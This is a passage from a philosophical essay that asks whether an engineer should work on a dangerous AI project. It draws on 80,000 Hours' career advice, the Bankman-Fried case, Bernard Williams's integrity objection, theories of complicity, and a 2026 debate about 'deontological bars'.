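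MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to apply similar reasoning to jobs. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Todd argued that Jeff Bezos's real contribution is smaller than Amazon's size suggests, because someone else would probably have captured the same market a little later if Bezos had not built the company. Todd added that Bezos could do far more good by giving his money away effectively. The host, the economist Russ Roberts, objected that utilitarians tend to emphasise what they can measure, and defended the pleasure people get from cheap books.

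Todd's point about money is the idea behind earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. MacAskill defended it partly on grounds of replaceability. Many effective altruists were young enough to act on such advice. Their average age was 32 in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites.

### Advice on AI company jobs

By 2023, readers of 80,000 Hours were asking whether to join companies that might cause the catastrophe they wanted to prevent. The charity published a guide that June. At the time, it thought the leading companies seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, but it was not confident enough to say which of them people should join.

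When announcing a rewritten guide, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that the charity had become more worried over the following year. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he had regained control within days. Several senior safety staff then left OpenAI, reportedly after it failed to give them computing power it had publicly promised. The overall recommendation in the new version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is "it's complicated".

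80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, security and governance are among the best available for reducing the risk of catastrophe. It expects the vast majority of other roles, including marketing and human resources, to speed up the development of dangerous systems. It advises people to avoid those roles unless they have great trust in the company's leaders, and it no longer gives much weight to the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. It advises people who do join to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit.

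80,000 Hours' 2026 page *What should you do next?* is more urgent, telling staff at AI companies that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who got the company to clarify its political activities, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast. So the question has shifted from whether to take the job towards how to use the influence it brings, by staying or by leaving.

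In a footnote, the charity discloses an indirect connection to the companies it assesses. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The charity's advice is therefore not an outside opinion, though it may still be right, and much of it is unflattering to the companies.

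### Support for Anthropic and its critics

Effective altruists helped create Anthropic, one of the companies in question. Seven people left OpenAI and founded it in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk, led its first investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, also invested early. Others in the movement encouraged engineers to apply, hoping that a careful company at the front of the field could do better safety research and push its rivals to improve. There is some evidence that it did influence its rivals. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to halt or restrict development influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

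Critics within the movement argue that Anthropic's founders did more to speed AI up than to make it safe. Several of them had built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they then gave the industry another strong competitor. Bostrom's arithmetic partly supports the critics, since he thinks a delay is well worth it if it makes the technology even slightly safer. Defenders reply that ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, which is the replaceability argument applied to money. They may be right about the funding, but it is less clear that the company could have recruited so many safety-minded researchers without the movement's approval.

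Some staff have tried to guard against talking themselves into staying. One researcher who joined in 2021 wrote down the events that would make him quit, such as a severe or deliberate breach of the company's safety policy, and decided that neither his pay nor his planned donations would count as a reason to stay.

### What the movement endorses and what its members believe

Effective altruism does not officially require consequentialism. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it as combining compassion with evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others, as quoted in Shultz's (2026) critique of the movement, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. MacAskill (2019) argues in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that it differs from utilitarianism because it does not tell people to sacrifice everything or to violate constraints for the greater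 good. Ord warns in *The Precipice* against acting without integrity, because one person who does so could stain the whole cause.

The movement's members hold much less mixed views. In Rethink Priorities' 2019 survey of the movement, about 70% of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism and roughly another 10% towards some other form of consequentialism. Only a few per cent chose deontology. The philosophers in the PhilPapers survey endorsed consequentialism and deontology in almost equal numbers. The 2019 respondents volunteered, so they may not represent the whole movement, but the gap between them and the philosophers is too big for self-selection to explain fully. A newcomer would read that constraints matter and then mostly meet people whose own theory doesn't treat constraints as basic.

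### The Bankman-Fried fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous example of earning to give. MacAskill suggested the idea to him when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He became a trader, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by 2022 was funding work on AI risk and pandemics. FTX collapsed that November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

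There is evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried's moral views contributed to the collapse of FTX. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work. In a public interview a few months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it, and to consider taking it repeatedly. Someone who finds that attractive is likely to run a financial company badly, because repeating the bet raises the expected number of Earths while making total loss almost certain. If each win doubles the number of Earths, the expected number after ten rounds is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.2, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in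 840.

But after the collapse Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, and plenty of people commit fraud with no philosophy at all. MacAskill responded that effective altruists should firmly reject the idea that the ends justify such means. The fraud was a terrible choice even by its results, since it ruined customers and the causes Bankman-Fried funded. His reasoning probably made it easier for him to set rules aside, but nobody can show that he would have been honest without it.

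Effective altruism's leaders have to account for how they responded to Sam Bankman-Fried's conduct, as well as for his beliefs. *Time* reported in 2023 that colleagues had warned some of them about his conduct years before FTX failed. Dina (2026) notes in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that critics have also accused the movement of enabling him.

Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky (2022) described the underlying danger in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Maximising one thing means giving up everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they disagree about what it is and cannot reliably measure it. Karnofsky thought that most of them avoided the danger through moderation and ordinary decency, and that the movement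 should keep encouraging both. This defence is awkward because it means members behave well partly by not fully following the movement's central idea.

### The movement in 2026

The movement is now richer and more controversial than before the fraud. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the shares will go to public benefit, counting a company fund and staff donations. Not all of this will reach the movement's causes. Coefficient Giving alone has directed over $8 billion to charitable work since 2014.

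The Trump administration has made effective altruism a target, arguing that the worldview behind AI safety would let China win the AI race (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A memo that circulated in the White House accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from the movement, and Daniela Amodei says she does not identify with the term. Concern about extinction has spread well beyond the movement. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

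Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, argues that utilitarians can often persuade themselves that self-serving acts are for the general good, especially when money is supposed to bring about that good. The new wealth at Anthropic strengthens this temptation, because staff can now tell themselves that by staying they both make AI safer and fund good causes. Many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

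Suppose the engineer would forfeit $5 million in shares by leaving, and had planned to give it all to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. Her donation would save 1,000 people. On a project that threatens a billion people, raising the chance of disaster by one in a million would kill as many in expectation. In the previous section's case where she was harder to replace, staying raised the risk by twenty times that much, so her donation would offset only a twentieth of the expected deaths. In the starting example, she already had a reason to stay because she was making the project safer, and her donation would add only 1,000 to the 20,000 lives that staying saved in expectation.

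## Does it matter that I would be the one doing the harm?

The engineer's successor, her warnings and her donations can all go into one calculation of expected deaths, in which it makes no difference who causes a death. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought that ignoring who causes a death was a serious mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), much of his work is about how moral theories can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life projects.

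### George and Jim

Williams described his two best-known cases in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Williams attacked it.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that he is not keen on it either, but that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

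Jim, on a botanical expedition, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers to discourage protest. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

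A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would consider both answers obvious. Williams thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George and probably right about Jim, though not obviously right. So his objection applies even when utilitarianism gives the right answer. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), he objects that the utilitarian way of thinking misses why George and Jim find their decisions difficult.

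The engineer's choice looks like George's, since both involve a job that someone less scrupulous would otherwise do. But in the starting example, she saves 20,000 lives in expectation by staying, far more than Jim could save. She therefore needs to know why George's case differs from Jim's.

### Whose doing is it?

Consequentialists value states of affairs, and they do not think an outcome is better or worse because somebody else's decision helped to produce it. Williams infers that they must accept negative responsibility, the claim that a person is as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He admits that this claim has a high-minded appeal. Most people agree that a benefit matters equally whoever receives it, and negative responsibility applies the same impartiality to the question of who causes a harm.

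Williams objects that this ignores the other person's part in what happens. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people, but Jim has not made Pedro shoot. If the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying. Jim's refusal only gives the soldiers an opportunity to carry out projects of their own. Likewise, if George turns down the job, the research that follows is part of his rival's project, not George's.

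Williams relies on the difference between my projects and someone else's. This is not quite the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which he considers important but too unclear to settle very hard cases.

Negative responsibility also gives the least scrupulous people a lot of control over what everyone else ought to do, which is awkward when the work is on a dangerous technology. An employer could give the engineer a duty to stay just by lining up a reckless successor. If one company is careless, everybody who fears it has a reason to join a slightly less careless competitor and help it win. A consequentialist can fairly reply that bad people affect our duties on any theory, since a surgeon has to work harder when somebody starts a war. But on most theories, the surgeon's new duties do not include taking part in the harm.

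Williams accepts that if Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. He also finds it hard to imagine anyone thinking that the shooting was none of Jim's business. He rejects only the claim that Jim would be as responsible as if he had done the killing himself. Williams does not say how much less responsible Jim would be, so the engineer cannot use his argument to work out how many lives would be enough to change her decision.

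He also doesn't fully explain why the distinction matters less for Jim than for George. He asks whether it matters that the villagers are actual people in front of Jim rather than hypothetical, future or distant ones. Most of the people the engineer's project threatens are far away, so that principle would be convenient for her, but their deaths would be no less real.

Two other differences seem more important. Jim would do one terrible thing, while George would have to do the research every day for years, well enough to keep the job. Jim also knows what will happen if he refuses, while the older chemist is guessing about the rival. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1981), Williams limits the problem to "reliable" choices, where refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to a worse outcome. He adds that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its benefit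 has to be. The engineer can only guess about her successor and her own influence, so her case is closer to George's than the size of the stakes suggests.

### The integrity objection

Williams's other argument concerns what happens to a person who thinks like a utilitarian. Utilitarians can accept its starting point, that people become happy by caring about things other than happiness. Some of these are mere tastes. Others are what Williams calls commitments, such as devotion to a person, a cause or a career, and people build their lives around them.

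A utilitarian has to treat his own commitments as one set of satisfactions among everyone's, and drop them whenever that would raise the total, which depends heavily on what other people happen to be doing. Williams thinks it is absurd to demand that someone set aside what his life is about because other people's projects have changed the total. The demand cuts him off from the convictions that his actions come from, and so attacks his integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness. A simpler version from Pomona College is that if you thought your commitments were no more important than anybody else's, you would not really have commitments.

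A utilitarian can reply that George's misery counts too. If the job would make him wretched for years, perhaps he should refuse it after all. Williams responds that George would feel wretched because he thinks the job is wrong, and by utilitarian standards it is not wrong, so his guilt is irrational. Utilitarians have good reason to give such feelings no weight. Otherwise, if a prejudiced majority found the mere presence of a harmless minority unpleasant enough, their discomfort could justify removing the minority. A utilitarian who ignores the majority's discomfort should, to be consistent, ignore George's too.

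The integrity objection can apply even when no other person, such as Pedro, would cause the harm. A novelist could raise it if a utilitarian told her to give up writing and work on flood relief, although nobody caused the flood. Conversely, a chemist with no strong feelings about weapons could still say that his rival is responsible for his own research. Refuting the integrity objection may therefore not refute the argument about responsibility, or vice versa.

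The weak point of the integrity objection is that people can build their lives around bad things. Williams's examples of commitments include a career and one's own genius, and many people who build dangerous technologies are committed to both. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, points out that people often form their central projects when young, in a particular family and class, and lose autonomy if they never question them. He also notes that women's demands for equality disrupted the central projects of many men, which was not a good reason to refuse those demands. Railton seems right, and a commitment has to survive some scrutiny before it can justify anything, though George's opposition to chemical weapons would hold up well.

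### Can a consequentialist have commitments?

Railton, himself a consequentialist, mainly replies that consequentialists need not think like Williams's utilitarian. Like most consequentialists, he judges acts by their results without asking people to calculate them before every act. A tennis player obsessed with winning may play better if he learns to love the game for its own sake. Similarly, a "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to live the life that does the most good, and develops whatever loyalties and habits of thought will achieve it.

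Railton's example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda and sees her every other weekend. When she seems low, he makes an extra trip to be with her. The fare would have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, and Juan knows that sending the money would do more good. Railton says Juan's trip is wrong. But a man who would have sent the money would also be less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, so he would do less good over his life. Juan should therefore have a character that sometimes leads him to knowingly do the wrong thing.

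Railton could likewise say that George's refusal is wrong, but that it is good that there are chemists who would refuse. Williams had already attacked this kind of position. He argued that telling someone he acted wrongly normally implies that he should have decided differently. It can't imply that here, because we are glad that he is someone who decides as he does. We would have to want the world to contain people who, in certain situations, give the wrong answer when they ask themselves what is right.

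Railton replies that whether a theory is true and whether people should believe it are separate questions. If a demon punished humanity for failing to follow Kant, consequentialists would have good reason to become Kantians, but that would not show that consequentialism was false. This distinction defends the theory from the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't help George much, because he is asking what to do. If he accepts Railton's view, he knows that refusing is wrong and that he could take the job if he tried.

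In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue, against Railton, that a consequentialist's alienation comes from the conditions that govern his relationships as well as from his motives. Juan acts out of love, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his marriage was morally indefensible. That seems a reasonable condition for a husband to put on a marriage. A similar condition on George's opposition to chemical weapons is harder to accept, because that opposition is most likely to seem to have bad consequences just when someone offers him a job making them.

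### Emergencies and dependence on others

Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues against Williams that, in the world as it is, a valuable kind of integrity commits people to extremely demanding moral obligations. She argues that this follows from any plausible account of our obligations, including Williams's own. These obligations conflict with people's personal projects, and she considers it a strength of utilitarianism that it makes this conflict explicit. She also thinks people could achieve a world in which the conflict was no longer serious.

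*Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* disputes the analogy between rescuing a particular person in front of you and a general duty to help humanity, and denies that the analogy makes morality highly demanding. That reply offers the engineer little comfort, because if she believes her own estimate of the danger, she is in an emergency by any standard, and it would be strange for her to spend her evenings on a hobby. But Ashford's argument supports a duty to make large sacrifices, which is different from a duty to do work that one finds abhorrent. George could give up his free time to campaign against chemical weapons without ever making one. Railton makes a related point about negative responsibility, which he thinks people should mostly discharge by supporting better institutions instead of trying to save the world alone.

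The most uncompromising recent reply is Venkatesh's thesis *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, which defends utilitarianism against three objections found in Williams. Venkatesh accepts that utilitarians must regard their projects as dispensable, and so cannot be committed to them in Williams's sense. He argues that such commitment is less attractive than it looks. Everybody's projects depend on the labour of countless other people, and someone who refuses ever to put a project aside for their sake fails to take that dependence seriously. (In his acknowledgements he thanks his partner for a kind of commitment that he endorses "despite Chapter Four".)

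This argument is persuasive about hobbies such as opera or mountaineering, but less so about George, who opposes chemical weapons for the sake of the people they would kill. Venkatesh could answer that those same people would be better off if George took the job, but that would move the argument from whether commitments are selfish back to the facts of the case.

### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

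Critics often accuse people who refuse of caring more about their own purity than about the victims. Glover's 1975 paper called this a "possessive attitude" to one's own virtue. The accusation is hurtful, especially to someone like Jim, whose refusal to kill would mean nineteen more deaths.

In his 1973 essay, Williams argued that accusing someone of squeamishness adds nothing to the debate. The accuser wants George to treat his horror at the work as an unpleasant feeling, but George experiences it as a judgement that the work is wrong. The accusation is unnecessary if George already thinks like a utilitarian, and it gives him no reason to start if he doesn't.

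Williams gave a fuller answer in the later essay, where he describes moral self-indulgence as caring more about one's image of oneself as virtuous than about whatever the virtue is for. A man has this motive if he acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde. Utilitarians can have this fault too. For the sake of the general good, someone might abandon a person who depends on him, mainly because he likes to think of himself as an impartial benefactor.

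A person who refuses may say that others will do the evil, but "not through me". Williams argues that these words do not express any motive by themselves. The person might fear moral contamination, be proud, or simply hate chemical weapons. Only some of these motives are self-indulgent, and Williams warns that it is hard to tell which one someone has, even in one's own case.

He does mention one piece of evidence, whether the person gives something up. If the engineer forfeits $5 million in shares and tells nobody why, vanity is an unlikely explanation. If she loses little by leaving and gains a large, admiring audience, she has more reason to examine her motives. A colleague who stays and enjoys thinking of himself as the only responsible person there has reason to examine his too.

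It defends George's character well, but it does not show that he made the right decision. If Jim refused and the villagers were killed, their relatives would complain that he could have saved them, not that his motives were bad.

### A duty to refuse, or only a permission?

Even if Williams is right, it is unclear whether George must refuse the job or is only permitted to. Samuel Scheffler, whose proposal Railton discusses, would give people a prerogative, which means they may always do what has the best results but are not always required to. On that view, it would not be wrong for George to refuse the job or for another chemist to accept it to keep the zealot out.

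Williams goes further than that and thinks the utilitarian solution would be wrong in George's case. But his integrity objection depends on what George cares about. The older chemist also dislikes the weapons, but he has not built his life around opposing them, so integrity gives him little reason to turn down such a job. The objection therefore cannot establish that nobody should do the work.

Philosophers disagree about what integrity is, which makes it harder to derive a duty from it. Miller reports in *Integrity* that some consider it a purely formal matter of consistency, others connect it mainly with a person's identity, and others think it involves moral requirements. A ruthless weapons designer could be consistent and true to himself. If integrity includes moral requirements, he may lack it, but then those requirements explain why he should stop.

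Williams denies that integrity is a virtue or a motive. People show integrity when they act from what they care about most deeply, not when they think about their integrity. So if George should refuse, it should be because of what the weapons do to people, not to preserve his integrity. It therefore seems best to treat integrity as a permission to refuse that weakens as the stakes become larger and more certain. Anyone who thinks that every chemist has a duty to refuse needs a different argument, such as a constraint against the work itself or complicity (a share in the blame for what others do with it).

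### When the commitment is to prevent the disaster

Many people who work on dangerous technologies would say they are there to make them safer. Williams lists the abolition of chemical and biological warfare among the causes someone might support. Suppose George had devoted his life to that cause and believed he could serve it best by joining the laboratory and slowing its work. Telling him to stay out so that he takes no part in the harm would then attack his integrity.

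So the integrity objection can support staying as well as leaving, but it does not remove George's responsibility for what he does once he is inside. If he develops a nerve agent to keep his colleagues' trust, that is his own work, even though he does it for a good cause.

The content of the commitment matters too. If the engineer is committed to doing whatever lowers the risk of disaster, her decisions will depend, like the utilitarian's, on what the most reckless people in her field are doing. She may have to speed up if a rival does, or lie to a regulator if that would help. She would be wholehearted about her goal but have no settled view about what she was willing to do for it. She has more to be true to if her commitment includes limits, such as working only on safety and telling the truth about what she finds. The researcher who wrote down in advance what would make him quit was trying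 to set such limits.

She should also ask whether she wants the disaster prevented or wants to be the person who prevents it. If a more capable colleague offered to take over her safety work, and her first feeling was disappointment, she would have some reason to distrust her arguments for staying.

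## When does working for a dangerous project make someone complicit?

Complicity, unlike integrity, could give even a chemist who doesn't mind weapons work a reason to turn down George's job. But nobody can be complicit unless somebody else does wrong. If the directors of the engineer's project are doing wrong, it is more plausibly recklessness than murder, since they don't want to kill anyone but expose a billion people to a 10% chance of death without asking them. If the benefits are large enough to justify that risk, the staff have nothing to be complicit in. Even if they aren't, it would be odd to blame all 1,000 staff equally, because the lead designer decides how the system works, while a safety researcher tests it to try to make a disaster less likely and a cafeteria worker only cooks for the staff.

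### Sharing the aim

Catholic theologians have worked on this problem for centuries, because servants, nurses and soldiers often have to help with things they think are wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant commits no mortal sin by letting his master climb on his shoulders to get through a window and rape a woman, if he does it for fear that the master will mistreat or dismiss him.

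Alphonsus Liguori gave the theologians' distinction its standard form in the 18th century. A helper cooperates formally if she shares the wrongdoer's bad will, and this is always wrong. Material cooperation, in which she helps him without sharing his aim, can be permissible if her act is not wrong in itself and she has a good enough reason. She needs a better reason the closer her help is to the wrong and the more the wrongdoer depends on it.

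The lead designer shares the directors' aim of building the system quickly, so he seems to cooperate formally. His hope that nobody will die doesn't change this, because the directors hope so too. Their wrong is running the risk, and he shares their plan to run it. The cafeteria worker cooperates materially, and her work is only distantly connected to the wrong. The staff could bring their own lunch if she didn't serve them, and her need for wages is reason enough to do the job.

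The safety researcher opposes the danger, so her cooperation is also material, but it is much closer to the wrong. If the directors cannot release the system until she signs a safety report, her signature is almost part of the release. She would need an extremely strong reason to sign a report she doubted.

Judging complicity by intention is difficult because people can usually describe their own intentions favourably. A lead designer may insist that he only wants to solve an interesting engineering problem.

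### Joining the plan

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference she makes herself. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and each made practically no difference, because the others would have destroyed the city without him. If people were accountable only for the difference they make, hardly any of them would be accountable for the city's destruction.

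Kutz applies this to employees who deny that they took part, as Pauer-Studer (2018) explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. One is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company puts them in land mines as well as consumer products. Another is Miriam, a pacifist at a university laboratory, where the Defense Department pays for research that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

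Kutz would hold the lead designer accountable for the whole risk, and probably also the safety researcher, whose work, like Miriam's, makes sense only because somebody is building the system. The cafeteria worker is a harder case. She knows whom she is feeding, and Kutz thinks that any employee's attempt to disown the company's actions will fail. But she would cook the same lunches with the same intentions at a school, and it is hard to believe that she must answer for a billion possible deaths. Kutz could reply that she has joined only the plan to run a kitchen, but the same reasoning would let the lead designer say that he has joined only the plan to design a machine.

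Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people easily believe convenient things about their jobs. She would compare workers' accounts of their roles with what their institutions allow. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own courts, who from 1943 investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. Morgen arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and obtained a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. He took real risks and was deeply shocked when he discovered the extermination of the Jews. But he had no power to prosecute Hitler or Himmler for ordering it, and Himmler allowed Morgen's main trial because it would deter camp commandants from corruption.

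After the war, Morgen spoke as if he had been an ordinary judge. Pauer-Studer argues that he could not have been one, because a judge's work aims at justice and the SS courts made justice impossible. He was complicit despite his good intentions.

The safety researcher's employer is nothing like the SS, but she can ask the same question about her own role. Calling herself a safety researcher makes sense only if her findings can change what the company does. If managers overrule every result that would delay a release, her work may mainly let them tell regulators that they have a safety team. She should find out when her team's results last stopped or changed something. This is a good test for people who deny that they are complicit. It is less useful for a designer who readily admits that he builds dangerous things for money, though he has largely admitted his complicity already.

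### Making a difference through other people

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, rejects the idea that someone can be complicit without making any difference. He thinks principals commit a wrong themselves, while accomplices contribute to it through what the principals do. If a woman pays a hitman to kill her enemy, she causes the death, but only the hitman is the killer. The lead designer is probably a principal, since he and the directors create the danger themselves. The safety researcher and the cafeteria worker can be accomplices at most, and only if their work makes a difference to the wrong the principals commit.

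Kutz's best case against this comes from New Zealand. A man called Larkin overheard some people planning to burgle a liquor store and went, unasked, to keep watch for them. The burglary was already over when he arrived. But if he had stood there throughout and never needed to shout a warning, Kutz would call him an accomplice even though he changed nothing. The same would apply to an engineer who is on call the night a company releases a dangerous system but isn't needed. Kutz's verdict seems natural. But Gardner can reply that trying to help with a wrong is itself wrong, even when it isn't complicity, so the disagreement matters more to criminal lawyers than to someone deciding whether to take the job.

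Gardner is more useful on replaceability. He considers an arms dealer who argues that others would make the same sales if he didn't. The dealer must still justify his own sales, and he can cite his rivals' sales as a justification only if he trades to prevent them rather than to get rich.

Two safety researchers might have identical jobs in which each keeps out a careless rival. One took the job for that reason, while the other took it for the salary and thought of the rival only when a friend criticised her. By Gardner's reasoning, only the first can defend herself by pointing to the rival, whereas a consequentialist would see no difference in what they have done. Gardner seems right about how much credit each deserves, but his point is less helpful to someone deciding what to do next, because the researcher who came for the salary can now stay for the better reason.

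A person who resigns can also be complicit. Gardner thinks that wrongdoing by anyone is in principle everyone's concern, so failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes make a person an accomplice. Usually this failure doesn't, because people can control their own conduct much better than other people's. But the lead designer is unusually well placed to prevent a disaster. If he resigns quietly, knowing that the directors are about to release a component with a fault only he understands, his silence may make him complicit, which is one ground for a duty to warn.

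### Degrees of complicity

All of this would be easier if complicity came in degrees, and Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that it does. They make a helper's blame depend on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the helper is for her own act;
- how much she contributes, or might contribute, to the wrong;
- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

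In a 2017 summary of the book, they grade a helper's contribution by how close it is to the wrong, how often she makes it and whether she can reverse it. They treat people who carry out the wrong together as co-principals, a separate and worse category. The lead designer is probably a co-principal.

The safety researcher contributes more than the cafeteria worker and understands the danger better, but she does not share the directors' willingness to accept it. She therefore carries some blame if her work helps the project along, though much less than a colleague who runs the same tests and thinks the safety rules are a nuisance. The cafeteria worker contributes almost nothing, and she may have no responsibility at all if she has never had reason to think the project was dangerous.

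A helper can sometimes be more to blame than the person who commits the wrong. Lepora and Goodin imagine a man who threatens to kill another man's wife unless the husband shoots another woman. Pulling the trigger is worse than making the threat, but the man who made the threat is more to blame because the husband acted under duress. Something similar could be true of a manager who threatens to sack a junior engineer with a sick child unless she switches off a safety check.

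Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice on balance. They discuss the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled the camps and took a share of the food, so aid agencies that fed the refugees also fed the killers. Agencies that stayed could have been complicit in what the killers did and still been right to stay.

This seems the most sensible of the four theories for the safety researcher, because it lets her admit a share of the blame without concluding that she must leave. But it doesn't assign weights to its factors, so we can't use it to decide whether a brilliant researcher who hates the project is more to blame than a mediocre one who loves it.

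### Could everyone act on her reason?

Kantians can also test the decision to join by looking at its maxim, the principle behind it. Kant held that people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. A maxim of building dangerous systems for anyone who pays enough fails this test, because nobody could sensibly want to live in a world where every good engineer did that. An engineer whose maxim is to test such systems, and to resign if the employer hides the results, would pass.

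The hard case is the maxim that one should join a dangerous project to keep out someone more careless. If every worried engineer acted on it, dangerous projects would never be short of staff, and together the engineers would build something none of them wanted. But careless engineers will not follow a rule against joining, so a worried engineer who refuses may leave the work to them.

Kant notoriously thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Garrath Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, prefers Tamar Schapiro's reading. She argues that honesty is a way for people to deal with each other in good faith, and that it loses its point when one of them is planning a murder. On this reading, telling the murderer the truth would follow the letter of morality but betray its spirit.

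Garrath Williams extends this to jobs. In a decent institution, people uphold something worthwhile by doing what their job requires. If others betray the institution's purpose, doing the same job just as well can become complicity. For example, a researcher who reports a dangerous capability is doing what she should, but the same report could make her complicit if her managers plan to use it to sell the capability.

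He thinks people in rich countries are complicit in climate change just by living ordinary lives, though he hesitates to call them guilty because they have few ways to avoid complicity. An engineer has less excuse for staying on a dangerous project, because she can usually resign and still lead a normal life.

### The 2026 argument over a "deontological bar"

In 2026 these questions became a practical dispute among people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe. Some want to work with the least irresponsible AI companies and help them stay ahead, while others want to pause or ban the research. In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that each group worries the other is breaking a deontological bar, or constraint. People who favour a pause suspect there is a bar against supporting companies that are racing to build something that could end the world. People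 who work with the companies suspect there is a bar against some kinds of mass political campaigning.

Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would make the prisoners better off, but most people would want to say no. He tries three rules that might explain why.

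Under one principle, you should act as if everyone would follow your rule. This correctly forbids assassinating a bad leader, because no country could survive if everyone who disliked its leader tried it. But it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, because war would end if every country did so. If Ukraine did this alone, the result would be a disaster.

One possible rule is **not to be the first to break a norm that generally works**. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, since other countries have armies. But it is hard to tell when a norm has stopped working, and people who want to break one will always find signs that it has. The rule also permits too much. Mild misinformation is common online, so no working norm forbids it, yet Alexander thinks it would be wrong to exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog, even for a good cause.

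**One rule forbids doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others are already breaking the norm and you would lose to them by keeping it.** Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because it would lose a war without one, but a blogger must not lie, because he can survive without lying. It is hard to decide how large the loss must be for the exception to apply. Alexander thinks losing 10% of his subscribers to less honest bloggers would not be enough, but he can't say what figure would be, and he doubts that a forbidden act could suddenly become permitted at any particular figure.

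He says the AI companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars, so any norm against supporting them has thoroughly broken down. He concludes that neither group is currently breaking the rule that applies to it. He also notes that the same reasoning would let someone take the job as a slightly less brutal guard. He thinks that to turn that job down, a person must act as if everyone would follow her rule while knowing that they won't, which brings back the problem of Ukraine's army.

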